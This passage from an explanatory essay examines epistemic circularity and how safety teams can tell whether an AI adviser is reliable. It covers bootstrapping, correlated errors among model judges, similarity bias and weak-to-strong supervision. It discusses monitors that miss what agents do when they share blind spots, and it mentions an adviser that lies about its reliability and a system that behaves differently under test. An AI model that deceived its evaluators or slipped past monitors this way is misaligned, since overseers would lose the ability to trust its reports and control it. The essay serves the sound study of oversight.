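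This problem also affects theories other than reliabilism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that it affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable. Such theories make knowledge about reliability too easy to get, which philosophers call the problem of *easy knowledge*. Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism is less exposed to it because they require researchers to have reasons for thinking a technique reliable.

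William Alston named epistemic circularity and distinguished it from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Roxanne never uses "the gauge is reliable" as a premise, but she is entitled to her premises about the tank only if the gauge is reliable. Alston pointed out that a crystal-ball gazer could compile a record in the same way. If the ball were reliable, the record would be sound, but people who ask about the ball want to know whether it *is* reliable.

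### Why the ten days prove nothing

One diagnosis is that circular arguments fail to persuade, because anyone who doubts the gauge will also doubt Roxanne's beliefs about the tank. Persuasion matters for a safety case, which has to convince a regulator. But nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Roxanne starts out not knowing whether it works, and she still doesn't know after ten days.

A better diagnosis is that her check could not have gone badly. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls this a no-lose investigation. The investigator knows in advance that it will not count against a claim, and that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. He illustrates it with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to make up convincing ones if he hasn't. Either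 way the king hears stories of conquests, so even if they are all true, he is no better placed to judge the rumour than before. A safety team that asks its adviser to write the best possible case for the adviser's own reliability is in a similar position, unless an unreliable adviser would write a noticeably worse one.

In an abstract listed among PhilArchive's *Results for 'bootstrapping'*, Jonathan Weisberg compares bootstrapping to generalising from a small or biased sample. He argues that the problem can arise even for people who already know their source is reliable. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp reply that Weisberg is wrong to reject such reasoning altogether and that fairly modest restrictions on it are enough.

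Barnett thinks that Roxanne's mistake comes earlier, on the first day. In his view there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to judge itself. The fault is in believing a source about *anything* without a prior reason to think it reliable. (Kung and Yamada have also argued that there is no special bootstrapping problem.)

He argues that if Roxanne were justified in believing on the first day that the tank was full, she would also be justified in believing that the gauge was right that day, and on each of the other nine days. A gauge that picked at random among five possible readings would be right ten days in a row only about once in ten million attempts. So anyone justified in believing that the gauge was right all ten times would also be justified in believing that it was reliable. Roxanne is clearly not justified in believing that, so she was not justified in believing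 the first reading either.

Someone could object that small doubts add up, so Roxanne might be justified in believing each day's reading but not that all ten were right. Barnett answers that ten days are too few for this to matter. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time will be right on all ten days about 99% of the time.

This does not mean that people should ignore a source until they have verified it. They can give it partial trust. If a source either always answers yes-or-no questions correctly or always guesses, and the two possibilities are equally likely, the chance that its next answer is right is

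½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

Barnett calls this the source's *expected reliability*. Collecting answers will not inflate the source's apparent reliability unless Roxanne, or anyone else, gives each answer more than 75% confidence.

People can easily make this mistake with a good source. Barnett adapts an example from Weisberg in which Charles knows that his barometer is right either 95% or 100% of the time, with equal probability. He should therefore be 97.5% confident in each reading, but he treats every one as certain. After 100 days he believes that the barometer has made no mistakes. A 95% barometer would be right 100 days in a row only about one time in 170, so he becomes almost sure that his is perfect. Similarly, a team that knew its adviser was right about 95% of the time might use the adviser's own answers as the marking key, and come to think it was right more often than that.

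### When a result is evidence

Probability theory gives a more exact version of the complaint that Roxanne's check could not have failed. A result supports the claim that a source is reliable only if the result is more likely when the source is reliable than when it is not. As with the misalignment detectors, people should multiply their earlier odds of reliability by the chance of the result if the source is reliable, divided by its chance if the source is unreliable.

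Each day, Roxanne finds that the gauge agrees with her belief about the tank. Since she got that belief from the gauge, the chance of agreement is 100% whether or not the gauge works. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so her odds that the gauge works stay the same however many days she checks.

The readings do not help her either. If the tank is equally likely to be at any of the five levels, a perfect gauge and a gauge that picks at random will both read "full" on one day in five.

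An accurate dipstick would change this. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of matching the dipstick on all ten days, while a random gauge has about one chance in ten million. Ten matches are therefore nearly ten million times more likely if the gauge works than if it is random. Even if Roxanne had begun by thinking the gauge a thousand times more likely to be broken than to work, after ten matches she should think it almost ten thousand times more likely to work. The dipstick might also have shown her on the first day that the gauge was wrong.

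By this standard, a source's testimony about itself can sometimes be weak evidence. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets a stranger who is equally likely to be either and asks whether he is a knight. He says yes. A knight would always say yes and a fool would say yes half the time, so the ratio is 2, and the chance that he is a knight rises from 50% to 67%.

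But suppose that the stranger could also be a knave, who always answers incorrectly. A knave will claim to be a knight too. If all three types are equally likely, a "yes" raises the chance of a knight and the chance of a knave from 33% to 40% each, so Carol should still expect the stranger's next answer to be right only half the time. Asking an AI adviser whether it is reliable is similarly useless if it would lie about it. Asking is not much better if the adviser is honest but mistaken, since developers can easily train a model to describe itself as accurate.

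*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that when a witness has said a great deal, people can use her testimony critically to judge how reliable she is. For example, if she says the same man was in two towns at noon on the same day, people can tell without visiting either town that she has made at least one mistake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman made the related point that if vision went wrong at random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice.

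Even Roxanne could learn something this way if she knew a little about her car's recent use, since a gauge that climbs from ¼ to "full" during a long drive without a stop is probably broken. Titelbaum rules this out by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or partly refill it between readings. Consistency checks can therefore support reliability, but only by testing for errors that would produce inconsistencies. They will not detect a gauge that always reads slightly high, or an adviser that gives the same wrong answer however the team words the question.

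### Telescopes and thermometers

People have often come to trust instruments far beyond what their own senses could confirm. In August 1609 Galileo took Venetian senators up a bell tower, where they saw ships through his telescope two hours or more before anyone could see them with the naked eye. If the telescope had produced illusions, it would have shown ships that never arrived. So when Galileo reported a few months later that Jupiter had four moons, which nobody could visit to check, his readers had some reason to take him seriously.

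They also had some reason to hesitate. In 1610 Martin Horky complained that the telescope worked wonders on the ground but deceived people in the heavens, where it made single stars look double. He reasonably doubted that success on the ground carried over to the sky, which is different from objecting that the evidence was circular. The evidence from the ships was not circular, because the senators eventually saw them without the telescope.

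Thermometers are a harder case, because people first tested them by touch and now use them to correct the sense of touch. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. People began to trust certain glass tubes after noticing that the air or liquid inside expanded in things that felt hot and contracted in things that felt cold. The tubes then turned out to be steadier than people's hands. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in iced water, then puts both into lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, so people reasonably trusted it over their hands. They later used better thermometers to correct the early ones.

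It may seem impossible for a poor judge to establish that an instrument is better than the judge, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Say that a person who feels two baths picks the warmer one correctly 80% of the time, and a thermometer picks it correctly with probability *r*. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

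0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*)

A thermometer no better than a coin toss would agree with the person's hand on 50% of the pairs. One as accurate as the hand would agree on 68%, and a perfect one on 80%. So if they agree on about 80% over many trials, the thermometer must be much more accurate than the hand. This reasoning requires knowing roughly how accurate the hand is, and it fails if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

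Roxanne could only check the tank through her gauge. The senators could have used their eyes to discover that their instrument was wrong, and the early users of thermometers could have used their hands. The hands only had to respond to the water's heat independently of the thermometer. They did not have to be as accurate as the thermometer, or even right about every bath.

### Who marks the adviser's answers

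The same reasoning applies to three ways of marking the adviser's 500 answers. If the team has another copy of the adviser mark them, the copy will usually share the adviser's misconceptions. Suppose there are two possible advisers, one wrong on 5% of the questions and the other on 40%. If nearly all of their mistakes are settled misconceptions, a copy of either might approve 98% of the original's answers. A score of 490 would then be equally likely from both, and the team would learn as little as Roxanne did.

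Self-marking can still catch slips that one copy makes and another does not. It is also useful when the copy does more than give its opinion, as when it runs code that the adviser said would work. Whether the code crashes does not depend on what either copy believes, so the result is real evidence if somebody can confirm that the copy ran the code and reported the result correctly. A system can therefore take part in its own assessment without making it circular, as long as its word does not settle whether its answers were right.

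A smaller model that learned from the adviser's outputs looks more like a second opinion, which makes it easier to misuse. It is like a second gauge in Roxanne's car that a mechanic adjusted until it matched the first. The two gauges would agree whether or not the first one worked. Likewise, the smaller model's approval of the adviser's answers may only show that its training was successful.

The smaller model may have learned from other material, such as textbooks, so it could sometimes disagree with the adviser for good reasons. How circular the arrangement is depends on how much the smaller model's approval depends on what it learned from the adviser. The team can partly measure this, but only because people marked the adviser's 500 answers without the adviser's help. If the smaller model approves 470 of the 475 right answers and 24 of the 25 wrong ones, the ratio for an approval is 99%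 ÷ 96%, or 1.03, so its approval of a new answer is almost no evidence that the answer is right. If it approves only five of the wrong ones, the ratio is about 5.

The same concern applies to stepwise vetting. A chain in which people vet the first system and each system vets the next is not circular in itself, because no system vets an earlier one. But supporters of the plan often want each system to help train its successor too. The successor then learns to produce whatever its predecessor approves of, so it will probably pass the vetting whether or not it deserves to. Developers could reduce this problem by using a vetting system that took no part in the training, or by including tasks whose outcomes people or computers can establish separately.

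An evaluator with separate access to the answers is like Roxanne with a dipstick. If people establish the outcomes of the old studies for themselves, an adviser that was right only 80% of the time would score about 400 on average and have practically no chance of reaching 475. The actual score is therefore strong, noncircular evidence that the adviser does better than 80% on such studies. Lean gives mathematicians a separate way to check whether a proof is valid. Debate can sometimes give the safety team a separate check too, when a debater points to something the team can examine for itself.

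Separate access can also be partial. The team may have its own evidence that makes it 80% confident that an experiment was sound. An adviser that is always right will then have an 80% chance of calling the experiment sound, while one that guesses will have a 50% chance. If the adviser calls it sound, the ratio of these chances is 1.6, so the team has gained a little evidence that the adviser is reliable. This is not circular, because the 80% did not come from the adviser. But if the team's own opinion is mistaken, the same reasoning will lead it to favour advisers that share the mistake.

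The team can lose its separate access without noticing if its markers see the adviser's answers first and are drawn towards them, as participants in experiments by Recchia and colleagues seem to have been. The markers would be wise to write down their own answers before looking at the adviser's.

### Where every check has to start

A sceptic could say the markers are no better off than Roxanne. They used eyesight, memory and reasoning to learn how the old studies turned out, and they cannot show that these faculties are reliable without using them. Alston thought this was true of all our basic sources of belief. Ancient sceptics had already described the difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. It seems people can trust a source only once they know it is reliable, and can know it is reliable only once they know some of its answers are true.

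Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, presents this as a conflict about perception. It seems unreasonable to trust the senses without some prior reason to think them reliable, but it is hard to see where that reason could come from except the senses. Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, describes Cohen's solution as the claim that people can know *a priori* that their senses are reliable, by reasoning from suppositions instead of from what they have perceived. Even if this works for the senses, it would not help the safety team much, because nobody can tell that a particular fuel gauge or language model is reliable without examining it or learning something about where it came from.

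Crispin Wright suggests that people are entitled to trust their basic faculties without evidence, since no inquiry could begin otherwise. Critics reply that this gives a practical reason to trust our faculties but does not show that they are reliable. Van Cleve argues that people must accept some easy knowledge or give up on knowledge altogether. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article finds no completely satisfactory answer.

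If two people judge which of two baths is warmer, and each is right 80% of the time with independent errors, they will agree on 68% of the pairs. They will also agree on 68% if each is independently wrong 80% of the time. Their agreement therefore cannot show whether they are usually right or usually wrong, however many pairs they try. They have to start by assuming that their sense of warmth is better than chance.

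Barnett himself suggests that people may be justified in relying on their own perception and reasoning without first having evidence that these are reliable, although they need such evidence before they trust an external source, such as a gauge or a stranger. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid saw no such difference. He thought that using reason to defend reason was as absurd as asking a man whether he was honest. Barnett only sketches his case for the distinction here. If he is right, the safety team may rely on its own perception and judgement from the start, but it needs evidence that the adviser is reliable before trusting it.

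The team relies on its own faculties to test an AI, but people rely on the same faculties when they run drug trials and use thermometers. Even if no philosopher has fully answered the sceptic, the sceptic's objection applies equally to all of these, so it gives no reason to distrust AI advisers in particular.

Every check starts with some unproven trust, but that doesn't justify using one copy of the adviser to check another. Eyesight can conflict with touch, with instruments and with what other people see, and it has often turned out to be wrong. For example, a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. A second copy of the adviser, by contrast, gives the team hardly any new way to discover that the first was wrong.

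Alston also defended trust in our basic practices by arguing that we could give them up only with extreme difficulty, if at all. AI companies may come to depend on their models in a similar way. The OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask another Astra described something close to this. Such dependence could make it sensible to keep using a model, but it is not evidence that the model's answers are true.

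## What shared errors between evaluator and system do to the justification

Roxanne's beliefs about her tank came from the gauge, so they could never conflict with it. Few evaluators depend so completely on the system they judge. A human reviewer or a model from another company will catch some of a system's mistakes and miss others, and the value of their approval depends on how many they miss.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. An evaluator passes 90% of the right answers, which makes 810. If it also passes 10% of the 100 wrong ones, it approves 820 answers, of which 10 are wrong. An approved answer then has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before the evaluation. If the evaluator passes a share *f* of the wrong answers, the chance is

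0.1*f* ÷ (0.1*f* + 0.81)

When *f* is 60%, this comes to 6.9%. When *f* is 90%, it is 10%, and approval gives the team no information because the evaluator passes wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

The evaluator's overall accuracy can hide this problem. An evaluator that passes 90% of answers, whether right or wrong, gives the correct verdict on 820 of the 1,000 because most of them are right. The team therefore needs to know what share of *wrong* answers its evaluator passes. Shared errors raise that share, because an evaluator that relies on the same falsehood as the system will not detect the error in an answer based on it.

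Training can also raise *f*. Suppose *f* starts at 10%, and developers train the system until it no longer makes any mistake the evaluator can catch. Only 10 of the 100 wrong answers remain, and the evaluator passes all of them. The system has improved and is now right 99% of the time, but an approved answer is still wrong about 1.1% of the time. The evaluator was useful during training, but its approval no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

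### How many evaluators a panel is worth

An obvious response is to ask more evaluators. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Averaging the verdicts of *n* independent evaluators divides the variance, a measure of random error, by *n*. If the average correlation between pairs is *r*, it divides the variance only by

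*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent evaluators that a panel is equivalent to. With a correlation of 0.5 between evaluators' errors, ten evaluators count for about 1.8 independent ones, a hundred count for 1.98, and no panel can count for more than two.

Software engineers once hoped to get reliability by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs would fail independently. They had 27 programmers write a program from the same specification, then ran all the programs on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable individually, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

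Language models have more in common than those programmers did. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have all been wrong on fewer than one. When the models all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for such independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%.

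### A blind spot that every evaluator shares

The effective number describes the average overlap between pairs of evaluators. For a safety decision, mistakes that *every* evaluator misses may matter more.

Suppose that all the evaluators share a blind spot that makes them pass 5% of a system's wrong answers, and that each independently passes 10% of the other wrong answers. One evaluator then passes 14.5% of all wrong answers. About 6% get past two evaluators and about 5.1% get past three, but adding more evaluators can never reduce the share below 5%.

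Past a certain point, adding evaluators makes unanimous approval less reliable. Each evaluator also rejects 10% of right answers, so if those rejections are independent, a panel of three unanimously approves 73% of right answers and a panel of ten only 35%. In the earlier example, where the system is right 90% of the time, an answer that all three approve has a 0.8% chance of being wrong. If all ten approve it, the chance is 1.6%, because the extra evaluators reject more right answers but still approve the wrong answers in the blind spot.

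Correlations between pairs cannot reveal a blind spot of this kind. Suppose three evaluators each misjudge 100 of 1,000 answers, and any two share ten of these mistakes. Chance alone would produce that much overlap, so every correlation is zero and the effective number of evaluators is three. But all three are wrong together ten times if every pair shares the same ten mistakes, and never if each pair shares a different ten.

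In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves this point in general and measures how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on the same five of 63 programming problems.

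The format of the questions also mattered. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. All the models were wrong on ten of the questions without the options, but on none with them. In a large group, at least one model will usually pick the right option, if only by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make shared blind spots look rarer than they are.

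These results concern models answering questions, and all 67 models can be wrong while each gives a different answer. A team that compared the answers would then at least notice the disagreement. It is more dangerous when models give the same wrong answer or accept it from one another. The safety team's question is yes or no, so any two advisers that are both wrong about it will agree.

### Similar models give each other higher marks

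Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between models affects the results when one model judges or trains another. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not rise just because the models were accurate, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

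Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and average over the questions. For example, if one model gives two options 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. This method doesn't treat a near-tie between options as a firm choice, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

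Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If both are right 80% of the time and each question has four options, it is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.65

If these models actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.43. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

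Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others on 8,707 hard questions. The models answered each question twice, as multiple choice and in free text. The researchers calculated accuracy and similarity from the multiple-choice answers, while the judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

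Better models are more similar to good judges, so accuracy could explain part of the correlations. Controlling for accuracy lowered them, but they stayed positive for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the free-text answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If the small model's free-text answers were no better than its multiple-choice ones, the judge passed at least half of its wrong answers. That is close to the evaluator in the first example with *f* at 60%.

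A judge from another developer may still share the system's errors, and this overlap may be growing. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even after the correction for chance. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

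Their last experiment was on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels becomes more accurate than the labels. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four models of 1 to 3 billion, over 15 language tasks. On average, the stronger models began at 75.1% accuracy and the weaker ones, which had specialised in the tasks, at 79.2%. After training, the stronger models reached 82.5%. They gained more on tasks where the weaker and stronger models had made different mistakes. The correlation between the two models' similarity and the stronger model's improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

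This result makes sense if the student learns partly from what only its supervisor knows. Students trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on the true answers. A supervisor that made all the same mistakes as the strong model could not have corrected any of them. These findings don't establish that similarity *causes* higher marks or smaller gains, because the researchers could not make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

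### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues investigated which features of two models predict that they will make the same mistakes. Among the 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. The researchers also studied 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had been guessing. Every pair agreed more often than guessing would predict.

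On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added about 13.5. A team that picks the best model from each of two companies therefore gains a little independence by using different companies, but may lose more by choosing the most accurate models.

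The same researchers also used 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models' errors were correlated here too, so the overlap is not limited to exam questions. In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good judges would have rejected them too, but every firm would also reject a suitable applicant whom all the models underrated.

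Kim and colleagues also marked models' answers against a judge model's own answers instead of the official ones. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they gave credit for shared mistakes. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. Underrating is the error to expect when a weaker evaluator marks a stronger adviser by comparing answers. The team would then be unable to tell whether a poor score was the adviser's fault or the evaluator's.

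### Newer models

Most of the models in those two studies date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models still share errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses on 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In a larger comparison that added three Gemini models, the error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's models, so using models from different companies did not visibly reduce the overlap.

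Language models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

At least one pair of models appears to be an exception. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while several other models were very highly correlated. However, the study measured how far responses strayed from a standard of fidelity, not whether they were right, so the low correlation may not apply to an evaluator checking for mistakes.

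### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Models might fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Kohli estimated how accurate the panel of nine would have been if the models had differed in ability and found the same questions difficult, but had otherwise erred independently. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or about a third in the most generous version of the calculation. Goel and colleagues also found that pairs of models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

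A question can also have one especially tempting wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this across 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same mistake. Most pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than these estimates predicted. They also object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers, because a backup's usefulness depends on whether it fails in the same way as the system it backs up.

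These corrections may matter less than they seem to. If the adviser and its evaluator both fall for the same mistake, the team will get a wrong answer that the evaluator has approved, whatever the reason for the mistake. The question's difficulty does matter for choosing a remedy, since a different evaluator would help if the mistake is peculiar to those two models, but not if the question is one everyone gets wrong.

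Faulty answer keys are a more serious objection, because they can make models appear to share errors they never made. If the official answer is wrong and three good models all give the right one, researchers will record three identical mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by randomly reversing up to 10% of their labels, and the average correlation among ten weaker judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

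That test is less reassuring for strong judges, who make so few real mistakes that a few faulty labels can account for much of their apparent error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges independently make real mistakes on about 5% of 1,000 pairs. Each judge will appear to be wrong about 80 times. Both will appear to be wrong on the same pair about 30 times, compared with six expected by chance, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.3. For two judges who are right only 63% of the time, like the ten in the test, the same faulty labels would add about 0.01 to the correlation.

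So faulty labels could account for perhaps half of the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Wrong labels should also make strong judges seem to share errors with weak ones, and the correlation between those two groups was only 0.07, about what 3% of wrong labels would produce. The share of wrong labels could be higher if only strong judges notice the faults. On questions of preference or interpretation, it is unclear what counts as a wrong label. When three models disagree with most of the people Kohli relied on, the models may be wrong, or they may be reading the sentence more carefully.

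### A company that rates its own automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company notes that its own models made the ratings.

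The evaluator and the system are therefore closely related models, if not the same one. Claude may overrate work that resembles its own, as the judges in the study by Goel and colleagues did. If agents based on Claude wrote some of the records, the rating model might also accept their description of who did what.

Even a small error rate would distort the reported share. If Claude led 20% of the work, and the rating model recognised 90% of those cases but wrongly counted 10% of the rest, it would report 26% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). The February figure is evidence against a constant error like this, because the model would have reported about 10% even when Claude led nothing. The rise is therefore probably real, unless the error rate has grown. It could have, because more than 90% of the work is now at AL3 or above, so far more of it is close to the vague boundary between "collaborates" and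 "leads".

Outsiders could settle much of this by rating a random sample of the records without seeing the model's ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to host evaluators from other organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

Anthropic's monitoring figures raise a similar question, with more at stake. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, and that a monitor checked each action before they took it. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The monitor would block few actions if the agents behaved well, but also if it overlooked the same things they do. Reviewers cannot tell which is true from the 50 transcripts,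 because automated systems chose them. The company would learn more from a few hundred transcripts drawn at random from those that nothing had flagged.

### What lowers the chance that a wrong answer passes

The proposed remedies all aim to make evaluators more independent or to correct for their dependence. Each works only if it reduces *f*, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept.

Better ways of combining judges' votes do little to correct shared errors, and none can recover the right answer when every judge has made the same mistake. Kohli tried established methods that give more weight to better judges, and they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with the right answers available. Hossain and colleagues designed rules that discount agreement between judges who tend to err together. These rules helped against one kind of shared error that the researchers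 had created, but none of 11 tests on factual questions and code produced a valid case of the rules beating a plain majority vote.

The studies by Kim and Hossain and their colleagues suggest that using models from different developers helps a little. It may be better to choose models by how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou had each of their models respond 50 times to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together. The program saves more space when the responses share more patterns. After removing the effect of character frequency, they compared the models' errors on separate benchmarks. The excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar. They have not yet tested whether a panel chosen this way makes better decisions.

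The team could also add a much weaker model as a judge. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, strong and weak judges shared few errors, and adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The evaluator in the earlier example passes 60% of wrong answers, and 6.9% of the answers it approves are wrong. If the team also required approval from an independent judge that passes 66% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones, only 3.7% of the answers that both approve would be wrong. A second evaluator identical to the first would leave that share at 6.9%.

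The drawback is that the weak judge rejects a third of the right answers, so somebody has to look at those again. If the team instead lets all the judges vote, weak ones can outvote strong ones. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strongest models together. A weak judge may also be no help on questions beyond its understanding, where its verdicts are independent only because they are random.

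People may be less likely than other models to share the system's errors. Kohli puts the effective number for human annotators at between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with about 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models, although those people were judged against the majority opinion of people like themselves. But experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that human evaluators stay independent only if they reach their verdicts before reading the system's. And if developers have trained the adviser on human approval, *f* may be highest for the human reviewers the team is relying on.

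Formal checks reduce *f* the most where they apply, because whether a proof passes in Lean does not depend on what its reviewers believe. But they do not catch a mistake that the adviser and the team share about which statement needs to be proved.

Planting errors lets the team measure *f* but does not itself reduce it. The team could insert 60 known mistakes among the adviser's reports and see how many the evaluator passes. By the 3/*n* rule, an evaluator that catches all 60 probably passes fewer than 5% of mistakes of that kind. If it catches only 24, *f* is about 60% and its approval is worth little. The team can then replace the evaluator, or train it on the kinds of mistake it missed and test it again on new mistakes.

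The evaluator can catch all 60 planted errors and still accept every error that comes from a mistaken assumption everyone shares, because nobody will plant an error of that kind.

Comparing two reviewers' findings doesn't reveal how many errors both are bound to miss. Suppose each finds 20 errors in a report, and 16 are the same. The second reviewer has found 80% of the first one's errors, so if they work independently, each has probably found about 80% of all the errors, and the report contains about 25. Together they have found 24, which suggests that only one is left. But their counts would be the same if the report contained another 25 errors that both were bound to miss.

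## Do results on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

The safety team cannot count the errors that it and its adviser are both bound to miss. Researchers can count such errors in an experiment by choosing questions whose answers they know and hiding those answers from the evaluator. The evaluator, which might be a small AI model or a person who knows nothing about the subject, judges or trains a stronger system, and the researchers then check the results against the known answers. The weak evaluator stands in for people who have to judge an AI that knows more than they do.

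The hope behind these experiments is that an AI system that learns to be truthful where people can check its answers might also be truthful where they cannot. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) compare people who judge the claims of a very capable AI to hunter-gatherers who hear that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The hunter-gatherers could not tell whether that claim was right, so they could not directly train an AI to get it right. But Evans and colleagues expect AI systems to understand truth and evidence better as they advance, and so to get better at carrying truthfulness from one field to another. Shulman's plan for AI philosophy depends on a similar hope.

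They did not expect this of 2021 models. A model trained mainly on scholarly questions about politics might fail in a Twitter argument or on number theory. They also warned that a developer could build an AI that seemed truthful but lied under some special condition, much as Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had small language models supervise large ones. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

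They first trained a small model on the right answers to some task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a large model on those labels. The large model could have learned to reproduce the small model's mistakes, but the researchers hoped that the labels would only need to show it which task they meant, because it had already learned a great deal from its original training text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether a piece of code does what the user asked for.

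To find out how well the student could have done, they trained another copy of the large model on the right answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

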